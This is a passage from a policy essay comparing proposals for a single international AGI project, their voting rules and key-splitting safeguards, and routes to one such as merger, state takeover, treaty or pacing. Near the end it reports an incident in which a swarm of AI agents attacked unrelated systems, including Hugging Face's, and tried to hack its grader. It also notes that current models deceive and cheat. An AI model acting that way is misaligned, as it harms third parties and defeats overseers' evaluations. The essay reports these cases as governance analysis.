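2. They test each other's models, speed up safety research and agree on a plan for building more capable systems.
3. They combine their computing power, engineers and secret algorithms to build AI well beyond human level.
4. They distribute the results through remote access, secure data centres abroad and perhaps open-weight versions of weaker models.

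Security comes first because pooling everyone's best ideas before the project could protect them would mainly make them easier to steal. Companies could then raise their contributions in turn, so that none takes a large risk alone. One might commit 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then go to 3%. Companies could also sign pledges that take effect only once enough others have signed.

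Brundage's project would not be exclusive at first. Some countries might stay out, and there might be no international law requiring them to stop their own AGI work. Members would use their intelligence services to watch these countries and rely on staying ahead of them. Brundage leaves open whether working outside the project would later become illegal, what the military uses would be, and who could sell the technology.

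Brundage wants to put the most capable AI in one place while spreading out the power over it. Higher-stakes decisions would need agreement from more of the people affected. In an ordinary vote, a member with a secret AI project could vote to slow the joint project down and use the time to catch up. Brundage therefore suggests leaving some decisions to people chosen at random, who would have no such project to protect.

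The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, uses the same label for something closer to a large public research agency. CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, from early 2025, proposes that EU and European Economic Area countries found it with the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Political representatives of the member countries would sit on its board, and two independent expert boards would advise them. Companies could advise and contribute money but would have no vote.

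Universities and companies across Europe would do some of the research, and programme directors would have a lot of freedom to choose whom to fund. In-house teams would do the sensitive work, such as training the largest models. At least a quarter of the money and staff would go to basic research on making AI understandable and reliable.

CFG's institution would share a good deal with outsiders. It would publish the weights of its early models. If later models were too dangerous to publish, it would license their weights to companies it trusted, and eventually it might run the most dangerous models itself and sell only access to them. Countries could also become partial members and take part in less sensitive research.

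CFG's plan does not ban outside development, so its project would be one developer among several. CFG estimates that the first three years would need €30 to €35 billion, about €25 billion of it for data centres. At its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone would spend that much on computing in under a year. The European institution might produce good alignment research on this budget, but it seems unlikely to lead the field.

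### "Intelsat for AGI"

The most detailed design so far is "Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher William MacAskill set out for Forethought in January 2026. Its nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries and four countries with essential parts of the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill concedes that this arrangement is unfair to most of the world but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give other countries some influence over the United States.

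Any other country could buy equity and become a member. China would be welcome, but MacAskill presumes the United States would refuse to accept it as a founder. To make Chinese membership more likely, he also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, even though it makes the most advanced chips. Taiwan could still join as "Chinese Taipei", perhaps buying equity at a discount in return for providing chip factories.

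The ban on outside training is narrower than MAGIC's. Members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approved and its inspectors could check that the model couldn't automate much AI research. The reasoning, given in a companion note in Forethought's series, is that a project should restrict AI that speeds up AI research, because it is the most dangerous kind, and encourage AI that improves forecasting or moral reasoning, because it could help people manage the danger. The note says it is unclear whether developers can separate these abilities.

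The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to train models rather than train them itself. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt, and it would own the resulting models. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but would gladly make that trade for a lead long enough to let the project stop and start at will. This is a considerable gamble, because progress would speed up whether or not the project's leaders later used the lead to slow down.

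Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they neither attacked members nor trained frontier models without permission. They would receive cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

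Their share of the profits would come from a reserved 10% of the equity. Half of this would be divided equally among countries and half according to population. With about 190 countries in good standing, the equal half would give each of them less than 0.03% of the project. India, with almost 18% of the world's people, would get about 0.9% in total. A board seat requires an investment of more than 1%, so even India would have to invest money to get one.

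### Guarding against an American takeover

Under Forethought's plan, half of the computing power would be in the United States, which could seize the data centres once they had produced AGI. To guard against this, the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them unless six of the nine agreed.

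Mathematicians have known how to divide a secret in this way since the 1970s. In Shamir's secret sharing, which MacAskill mentions, the encryption key is a number hidden in a curve. For a threshold of six, the project would pick a random polynomial of degree five,

*f*(*x*) = *k* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*₅*x*⁵,

where *k* is the key. Each founder would receive one point on the curve. Any six points determine the whole polynomial and therefore *k*, while five points fit every possible key equally well. In practice, the arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, which keeps partial information from leaking.

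This protects a stored model much better than one in use. A data centre has to decrypt the weights to run a model, at least inside its chips, and a government that controlled the building might then be able to copy them. The kill switches would be the main protection in that case.

MacAskill thinks the United States would "plausibly" refuse the kill switches. In a milder version, each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own. This would be easier to accept but much weaker, since founders that together owned half the chips could destroy only half the project's computing power.

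### The voting rule

The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them, an average of just under 2% each. After the reserved 10%, the remaining 23% would go on sale in stages to countries, companies and individuals. Votes would depend on equity, and most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone.

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. They include which company to hire, what aims to give the AI, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and whether a country is in good standing. How much this rule restrains the United States depends on whose equity carries votes:

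| Who votes | US share | All nine founders | Can the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of all equity | 52% | 67% | No |
| Founders, plus other countries that have bought all 23% | 58% | 74% | No |
| Founders, plus other countries that have bought 11% | 67% | 86% | Just |
| Founders only | 78% | 100% | Yes |

If all equity carried votes, the nine founders together would clear the threshold for a major decision by only a third of a percentage point, so any founder with an average share could block one unless other voters supported it. If only the founders voted, the United States would have 52/67 of the votes, or 78%, and could pass a major decision alone.

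Forethought's text supports something in between. Its summary gives the United States 52% of the votes, as if all equity carried votes. But under the detailed terms, companies and individuals don't vote, while countries that buy equity do. The terms also list influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which implies that the 10% of equity reserved for countries in good standing carries no votes unless those countries join. On this reading, the United States would start with 78% of the votes, because none of the 23% of equity on sale would have been sold yet. Its share would fall only as other countries bought equity, and it would never fall below two-thirds if companies and individuals bought more than about half of the equity on sale.

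Two-thirds of the founders must also agree to a major decision, and this is the real check on American power. The United States would need the consent of five of the other eight founders, and any four of them could block it with about 7.5% of the equity between them. However, this condition appears only in the plan's summary and explanation, while the draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. The omission is probably a mistake, since MacAskill says the rule is meant to put meaningful constraints on American power, but a country that signed the draft as written would lose its main protection.

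The plan in Forethought's note would give its nine founding countries 67% of the votes. If they agreed, they could pass any decision over the objections of every other country. One reader objected that the plan would give the 67% to the Five Eyes and make them permanent dictators of the world. The Five Eyes would have about 60% if the eight smaller founders had equal shares, but the broader complaint about concentrated power is fair. On paper, the arrangement would be temporary, and a permanent one would replace it by 2045 at the latest.

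### One body for pre-training, many companies for the rest

The discussion of Forethought's 2024 essay on a single Western project produced a compromise called the "Pre-Training Project". One central body would do all pre-training and test the resulting models for catastrophic risks. It would do post-training (the later stages that shape a model's behaviour) only as needed for those tests and for building AI agents to help with its research. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, turn them into products and sell them.

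The proposal aims to stop Western developers from racing to build larger models, while preventing any one organisation from controlling the whole AI economy. The central body could not sell AI to the public, charge monopoly prices or use its models for lobbying, and outsiders would monitor it closely. The companies would compete for customers, which should keep prices down. The proposal's supporters admit that more work is needed to find out whether anyone could limit the power of a body with the world's best AI researchers, both human and artificial.

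A more practical problem is where to draw the line between the two stages. The proposal assumes that pre-training is the dangerous part of the race. But CFG pointed out in early 2025 that progress now depended heavily on post-training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting the right answer, and on using more computation to produce each answer. If that continued, the companies could race each other using the same base model. The central body would have to limit their post-training too, and the proposal would then look much more like an ordinary single project.

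The division might still improve security. If companies adapted the models on the central body's computers and never received the weights, thieves would have fewer places to steal them from.

### A company that the world can invest in

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes keeping AGI development in private companies and encouraging people and governments around the world to buy shares in them. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and promise not to nationalise them. Bostrom argues that property law is older and more trustworthy than any institution invented for AGI, and that this model could start immediately because it is close to the current arrangement.

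Bostrom's proposal allows for one company or several, and he doesn't favour either. In the single-company version, a publicly traded "AGI Corp" would buy its competitors, and the government would waive antitrust law and hinder anyone who stayed out. The government could even require a licence and grant it only to AGI Corp. This version could therefore be as exclusive within the United States as a state project, but other countries could still develop AI unless the United States persuaded them not to.

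AGI Corp might sell three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone in the world could buy the one-vote shares, but only citizens of countries that accepted rules on responsible AI could buy the others. Foreign rivals could invest too, perhaps up to 20% per country. China could then profit from an American success, which might make it a little less desperate to win. In the 2013 race model, this would lower China's enmity.

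Bostrom also argues that the model would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, while worldwide share ownership scores an estimated 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and both distributions are extremely unequal. Shareholders can also lose control of a company to its founders, particularly if the founders hold the shares with 1,000 votes.

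To deter the United States from seizing the company, Bostrom suggests putting some data centres abroad and giving a group of countries shared control over the rest. Each of *M* countries would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send the data centres a signed message, and the data centres would keep running only while at least *N* messages arrived. With nine countries and *N* set at four, it would take six countries withholding their messages to shut the data centres down. This is less likely to cause an accidental or spiteful shutdown than a switch that any one country could use.

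Bostrom acknowledges that some governments might prefer an Intelsat for AGI because it would seem more legitimate and their profits wouldn't be subject to American tax. China might also be more willing to close its own projects for an intergovernmental one than for an American company. But he thinks a treaty would take longer, governments would struggle to find the money, and a project with staff from all over the world would find it very hard to keep secrets.

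### Inspectors before a laboratory

Some AI safety campaigners consider a joint laboratory a distraction. They would start with a treaty setting "red lines", or limits that no developer may cross, and then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA publishes nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors to check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Altman and Hassabis have both called for a similar body for AI.

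The campaigners' main premise is that AI safety lacks enforcement more than it lacks research. They agree that merging the leading companies and pausing development might help, but they don't expect the companies' leaders to accept this. Governments could more easily found a new laboratory, but without a pause it would remain a generation or more behind the companies. A centre that did only safety research could not make anyone use its results.

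They also argue that political agreement normally comes before the institutions and technical details. The EU passed its AI Act before settling every threshold in it, and countries signed a general convention on the ozone layer two years before the Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited specific chemicals. The nuclear case fits less well, because the IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before countries signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that its inspectors now help enforce.

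The Acheson-Lilienthal report objected to relying on inspection alone because legal and illegal work look too similar, and the same objection applies to AI. But an exclusive project would still need inspectors. Both MAGIC's members and the founders of Intelsat for AGI would have to check that nobody was training large models elsewhere. Building the inspectorate first therefore makes sense even for people who want a joint laboratory later, and it would be useful even if the laboratory was never built.

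*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further than creating an inspectorate to oversee continuing development. It would halt dangerous advances in AI until development could proceed safely, while letting people keep using current AI that is safe. MAGIC would allow one laboratory to continue research that was forbidden to everyone else. Under the draft agreement, no one would need to trust such a laboratory while the halt lasted.

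### Who would choose the alignment methods?

Most of these designs say more about who owns the AI than about who decides how to align it. The answers below partly follow from their other rules:

| Design | Who would choose the methods | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Its own scientists | Member governments, by an unspecified procedure |
| Brundage's "CERN for AI" | The members' safety experts, under a joint plan | A wider group for the most important decisions |
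| CFG's "CERN for AI" | Its researchers, for its own models only | The board of member countries |
| Intelsat for AGI | The hired company | The United States on ordinary matters, two-thirds of votes on major ones |
| Pre-Training Project | The central body for base models, each company for its products | Whoever regulates the central body and the companies |
| AGI Corp | The company's managers | Shareholders and the host government |
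| Inspectorate | Each developer | National regulators, following international standards |

Of the proposed designs, MAGIC would come closest to having a single adopter of alignment methods, but its designers insist on provable safety, which already rules out many methods. A method that made today's models much safer might not be good enough without a proof. Hausenloy and colleagues also want MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries, because a technique for making models safer could also make them more capable. As a result, an outside inventor would know little about what MAGIC had tried.

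Brundage's second step would preserve some of the benefits of competition. Each company would bring its own methods, and experts from rival companies would try to break the resulting models. The members would then choose one system or a few to receive most of their resources, which would give companies a reason to expose weaknesses in their rivals' methods beforehand. They would have much less reason to do so after the choice, so the project would need to keep some of these critics independent.

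In CFG's institution, the leadership and one of the expert boards would draft a safety and security framework, and the board of member countries would approve it. The framework would apply only to the institution itself. CFG hopes it would set an example and lead other developers to compete on safety, but OpenAI, Moonshot and the others would still make their own decisions.

In Intelsat for AGI, the voters would decide what the AI should be aligned to. For example, they could forbid it to be loyal to any one country or person. They would also approve a scaling policy, which would set when to build more capable models. Forethought's list of major decisions doesn't include training or testing methods, so the hired company would normally choose these, and the United States could overrule the company with its simple majority. Replacing a company that refused to use a good method would be harder,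 because the choice of company is a major decision and needs a two-thirds vote. Founders who care about alignment methods should therefore try to have the most important tests written into the scaling policy, where changing them would also need a two-thirds vote.

The Pre-Training Project would do the least to reduce the number of companies that have to adopt alignment methods. Developers apply many current methods, including training from human feedback, after pre-training, so five or more companies would each decide how to use them. One company could undo another's work by releasing a badly aligned version of the same model. The central body could help by testing post-training techniques and refusing to supply the model to companies that used unsafe ones, although the proposal doesn't explicitly give it that power.

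AGI Corp's host government could block a product or stop further training until the company met a safety standard. But Bostrom expects AI to improve too quickly during an intelligence explosion for ordinary regulation to keep up, and compares regulating it to running a military campaign by issuing rules. Decisions about alignment would then depend on a few executives' judgement. He suggests putting government officials inside the company or giving it a permanent oversight board, either of which would also work for a company hired by an international project.

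An inspectorate would let each developer choose its own alignment methods, though it could require all of them to pass the same tests. This works best for methods whose results an inspector can measure. To check how a company trained a model, or whether it had quietly weakened a monitor between visits, inspectors would need the kind of inside access that embedded evaluators now have at Anthropic.

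MacAskill has become more doubtful about an international project since drafting his plan, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Those incentives helped spread training from human feedback, but they haven't done the same for methods that customers can't see. If Forethought's newer view is right, persuading many developers to adopt alignment methods will be less of a problem than most of these designs assume.

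## Could the world get to a single project?

A single project could come about through a voluntary merger, a state takeover, a treaty or one developer's runaway lead. People publicly debated all four in 2026, but none looks close to happening.

### A voluntary merger

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

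The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, with the clause intact. But Altman's newer statement, *Our principles* (2026), omits the clause, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman promises to be transparent about when and why the company's principles change, but he doesn't mention this change. He says only that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

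The clause would be hard to apply now even if OpenAI still stood by it. OpenAI would decide which rivals were value-aligned, and the promise covers only a rival that gets close before OpenAI does. Anthropic and OpenAI have equal model scores, so neither is clearly first. If Anthropic had made the same promise, each company might think the other should step aside.

OpenAI's leaders also now argue against concentrating AGI in one place. Euronews quotes a post in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and said the answer was for nobody to have it. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

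Investors are another obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth more than a trillion dollars. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. By late November its shares were trading. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, its chair, Bret Taylor, said the change would let the company "keep pushing the frontier of AI". Both companies are public benefit corporations, so their directors may weigh a public mission against profit. But shareholders normally vote on a merger, and they would have to agree on what each company was worth even though either might soon pull ahead.

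American law also bars mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Under guidelines that the competition agencies published in 2023, officials square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the results. They presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the total by more than 100 points, to above 1,800. If OpenAI and Anthropic each had 30% of the market, their merger would exceed both thresholds, because together they would contribute 60² = 3,600 points instead of 30² + 30² = 1,800. The companies could try to rebut the presumption, and the agencies could choose not to sue.

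AI companies already face a lawsuit over an alleged agreement that falls far short of a merger. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September for allegedly agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, and two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, but they don't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

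AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, but the government has shown little sympathy. The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect their businesses from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the companies' sincerity, Law360 reports in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Some critics of the administration are just as suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

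Ordinary safety work may not need an antitrust exemption. The competition lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for it than the debate suggests. For example, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government approve voluntary agreements between competitors, which gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. Whether a joint slowdown counts as safety work is still disputed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put that question to several contributors in November in *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

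The law gives a merged company more freedom to slow down than separate companies that agree to do so. The lawsuit rests on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements between competitors but not decisions made within a single company. If regulators let OpenAI and Anthropic merge, the new company could slow down as much as it liked.

### A state takeover

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress*. All 12 members approved the report, and its first recommendation is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report defines AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most people call superintelligence.

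The commission asked Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Defense Department to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which makes manufacturers fill those orders before others. The companies would have received public money to go faster but stayed separate rather than joining a single project, and neither measure concerns safety.

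Tegmark (2024), a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, replied the next day in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, calling an AGI race a "suicide race". He argued that AGI would set off an intelligence explosion that nobody has a reliable way to control, so winning the race would not give the United States the power it wanted. He wanted the country to build specialised "Tool AI" for industry, science and defence.

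This is a strong objection to a project whose stated purpose is to race, but it doesn't rule out a state project set up to go slowly. Tegmark also goes too far in accusing the commission of "scientific fraud", since researchers disagree about how hard it would be to control AGI.

The US government could probably afford a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo space programme. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) put peak annual spending on the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion today, and on Apollo at 0.8%, or $244 billion. They estimate that a national project with annual spending on Apollo's scale could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's.

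Epoch AI estimates that private companies now invest nearly $1 trillion a year in AI infrastructure, about four times the Apollo figure. The government would therefore contribute mainly by combining what companies already own. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power and bring progress in scaling forward by about a year. They warn that a war over Taiwan, which might prompt such a project, could also cut off its supply of chips.

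Taking the companies over would be much more expensive than funding a new programme. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes. At a trillion dollars each, OpenAI and Anthropic alone would cost as much as eight years of spending on Apollo's scale. The government would also need legal authority. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills because Congress hadn't authorised it.

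Some people want the government to take over the AI companies without paying their owners. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. Some readers took this as a call for a bailout, so a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), explained that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. It looks doubtful that the act allows this, because it mainly lets the government put its own orders first, and Congress let the act's original power to requisition property lapse in 1953. A takeover would probably need a new law, and confiscation without payment would probably fail in court.

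Partial ownership has more powerful supporters. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June President Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, days after Senator Bernie Sanders made a similar argument. In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described talks about such a stake. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) replies that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control.

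A 5% stake in each company would give the government about $50 billion of shares in each but very little control. The stake could also make a slowdown harder, because a regulator that held back a new model would reduce the value of the government's own shares. Even if the government owned the chips and weights, it could not force engineers to stay, and it could lose many of the people who know how to improve them.

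### A treaty

The United States and China talked about AI in 2026. Before a dialogue planned for September, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share research. That month, President Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, and the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded.

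A hotline doesn't commit either country to building anything more slowly, but small agreements can come shortly before larger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their own hotline in June 1963 and signed the partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later, although they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958.

Other governments and some companies want international rules too. In late September, Tegmark's institute responded to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a joint statement by heads of state. That week, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable and called for global standards, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI had already listed global standards among its aims in a public policy agenda published in June (OpenAI, 2026). Such standards,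 or even the inspectorate Altman has called for in the past, would let OpenAI and its rivals stay in business.

A treaty for a single project would have to go much further, and it would face the Baruch Plan's problem of deciding who gives up what first. American ratification needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president could sign a less formal agreement alone, but the next president could abandon it.

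Time is also short. The Intelsat countries needed two years to reach an interim agreement about satellites, even though the Soviet Union wasn't involved and one country held most of the technology. If AI research is speeding up as much as the companies report, a treaty that took two years to negotiate could come too late to make the most difference.

### One developer pulling ahead

One developer could also become the single project without anyone's agreement, by getting so far ahead that the others no longer mattered. Current leads don't suggest that this will happen. The two leading companies are level, and the best open-weight model is about three months behind on Raschka's measure.

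A short lead could become more valuable, though. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. If this eventually made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of research at the old pace.

The trailing company would get the same boost three months later, so the lead in months wouldn't necessarily grow. To become the only developer, the leader would have to use those three months to stop its rivals or buy them out. It would also have to prevent them from stealing its weights or training on its models' answers. Limited computing power might hold it back as well. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing doesn't go to frontier development, and the leader couldn't take control of all those chips in a few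 weeks just by having a better model.

This route therefore depends on a very fast intelligence explosion, and most proposals for slowing AI down would make such an explosion less likely. In November, Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human help.

### Could a project stop outsiders from building a rival?

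However it came about, an exclusive project would have to keep other people from training frontier models. The most obvious way is to control chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At that ratio, a 100-day training run on Colossus 2 would take almost four years at Horinger. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

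Chinese developers are nevertheless only months behind. They can combine computing power from several sites, rent more abroad and learn from American models, so a large gap in computing power doesn't produce an equally large gap in capability.

Smugglers also get around export controls. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The government can also loosen the controls, as it did in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers.

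The largest data centres are the easiest for inspectors to find, but a dangerous training run might not need one. Berg and Ho calculate that the run in their scenario would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Forethought's draft treaty would forbid unapproved runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 1/200 of the compute in that scenario. By the same arithmetic, a run of that size lasting 100 days would need about 37 megawatts, roughly what 30,000 American homes use. If it lasted 300 days, it would need a third of that power.

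Inspectors would therefore have to check many ordinary data centres, including a lot that belonged to companies with no interest in AGI.

Training also keeps getting cheaper. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Berg and Ho assume that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year. Together, these trends would cut the price of a given level of capability each year by a factor of

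2^(12/8) × 1.3 ≈ 3.7.

After three years, a model that needs $1 billion of computing today would need about $20 million. To keep that model out of reach, governments would have to lower their computing limit by almost two-thirds every year. Both trends may change, but if AI is speeding up AI research, algorithms are probably improving faster than they were in 2024.

The number of large models is growing too. Epoch AI projects that around 30 notable, publicly announced models will have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. An exclusive project would be much easier to enforce now than in a few years, when many more companies would have to stop training models this large.

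Open-weight models would help outsiders even under a perfectly enforced ban on new training runs. If every government banned new releases tomorrow, outsiders would still have a model about as good as the best publicly available one of early September 2026. They could use it in their own research and adapt it with far less computing than it took to train.

Chip controls and inspections could probably delay a determined state by a few years and keep out most companies for longer. A project that expected to need decades to solve alignment would eventually have to extend its controls to quite small amounts of computing, which many more people would resent.

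### Slowing down without merging

Some people in the industry want the main benefit of a single project, time to make AI safe, without creating one. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Amodei took up the phrase in September. His essay gives the recent acceleration as one reason for slowing down. The other is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet.

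He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company takes in embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

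The first step has begun. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, says that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. The White House Accord encourages similar checks at the companies that signed it. The lawsuit and the administration's hostility to an exemption are obstacles to the second step. The hotline is a very small part of the third.

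Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks stopping is infeasible, would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would postpone enormous benefits. He also thinks AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so he thinks even an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

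These arguments are reasonable but limited. The risk of an authoritarian state building AGI first is a reason not to stop alone, but a much weaker reason to reject a pause that China also joined. The extra year or two is also more time than the American lead allows, so the plan seems to depend on its third step, which is the furthest from happening.

Some critics think Amodei asks for too little. Miotti (2026), one of MAGIC's designers, wants governments to ban superintelligence now, as he argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks the plan trusts the industry to regulate itself. Banks tolerate supervisors in their offices because the government requires them to. Evaluators at Anthropic are there by invitation, without that government backing, and they may hope to work for the company because it pays so well.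 Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts it approved.

OpenAI's rules for its assessors include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which partly address the worry about jobs. But they don't address Karpf's main point, because OpenAI wrote the rules and could withdraw the assessors' access. Amodei's November essay proposes making embedded evaluators a legal requirement, which is much closer to what Karpf wants.

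On the other side, people who worry more about monopoly or state power than about runaway AI see pacing as an excuse for one or the other. The administration's charge of moat-digging and R Street's warning against central control are examples of this view. Leading companies would benefit from a speed limit that kept their rivals behind them. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would weaken this objection by letting followers keep catching up, but it would also reduce the leaders' lead.

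Even if all three steps succeeded, every developer would still choose its own alignment methods. Pacing would give each developer more time to adopt a method and less reason to fear the tax. Evaluators could report a company that quietly dropped a method.

### What a shock could change

MacAskill, who designed the "Intelsat for AGI" proposal, argues that a shock could make an otherwise unlikely international project possible. Early nuclear history partly supports this. Bohr's appeals for international control failed in 1944, but the Acheson-Lilienthal report was ready seven months after Hiroshima. The report was a serious plan, but it did not lead to an agreement.

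The response to a shock depends on whom people blame. If an American model escaped control and did great damage in several countries, governments might well conclude that nobody should be racing. If a Chinese model did the damage, or if China announced a more capable system than any in the United States, Americans would probably demand a faster national programme. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 led Congress to create NASA within a year, and cooperation in space came much later.

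METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in late August 2026. By the end of September, the heads of the leading companies had called for a slower pace, the White House had its Accord, and the United States and China had begun work on a hotline. Governments and companies moved quickly, but everything they did left the developers separate. Amodei thinks people found the incident easy to dismiss because it hurt no one and did little economic damage. A worse incident might lead to stronger measures.

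The main weakness of relying on a shock is having to wait for one, and Miotti objects to waiting for "another warning shot". The shock would have to be bad enough to change governments' minds without leaving them unable to act, and nobody can arrange that.

### Which conditions hold in December 2026?

| Route | What it needs | What holds now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary merger | Willing executives, shareholders and regulators | The leading companies cooperate on safety | OpenAI's leaders favour competition, and the administration rejects even an exemption |
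| State takeover | A new law, money for the owners and staff who stay | The president is open to owning shares | Any law or official plan for taking control |
| Treaty | The United States and China both willing to be bound, with inspections | Talks and work on a hotline | Any limit on development, or an agreed order of steps |
| One developer pulling ahead | A lead that grows and that rivals can't copy or steal | AI is speeding up AI research | A clear leader |
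| Keeping outsiders out, by any route | Control of chips, inspection of data centres and limits that keep falling | American and allied control of the best chips, though it leaks | Inspectors with legal powers, and any way to recall open weights |

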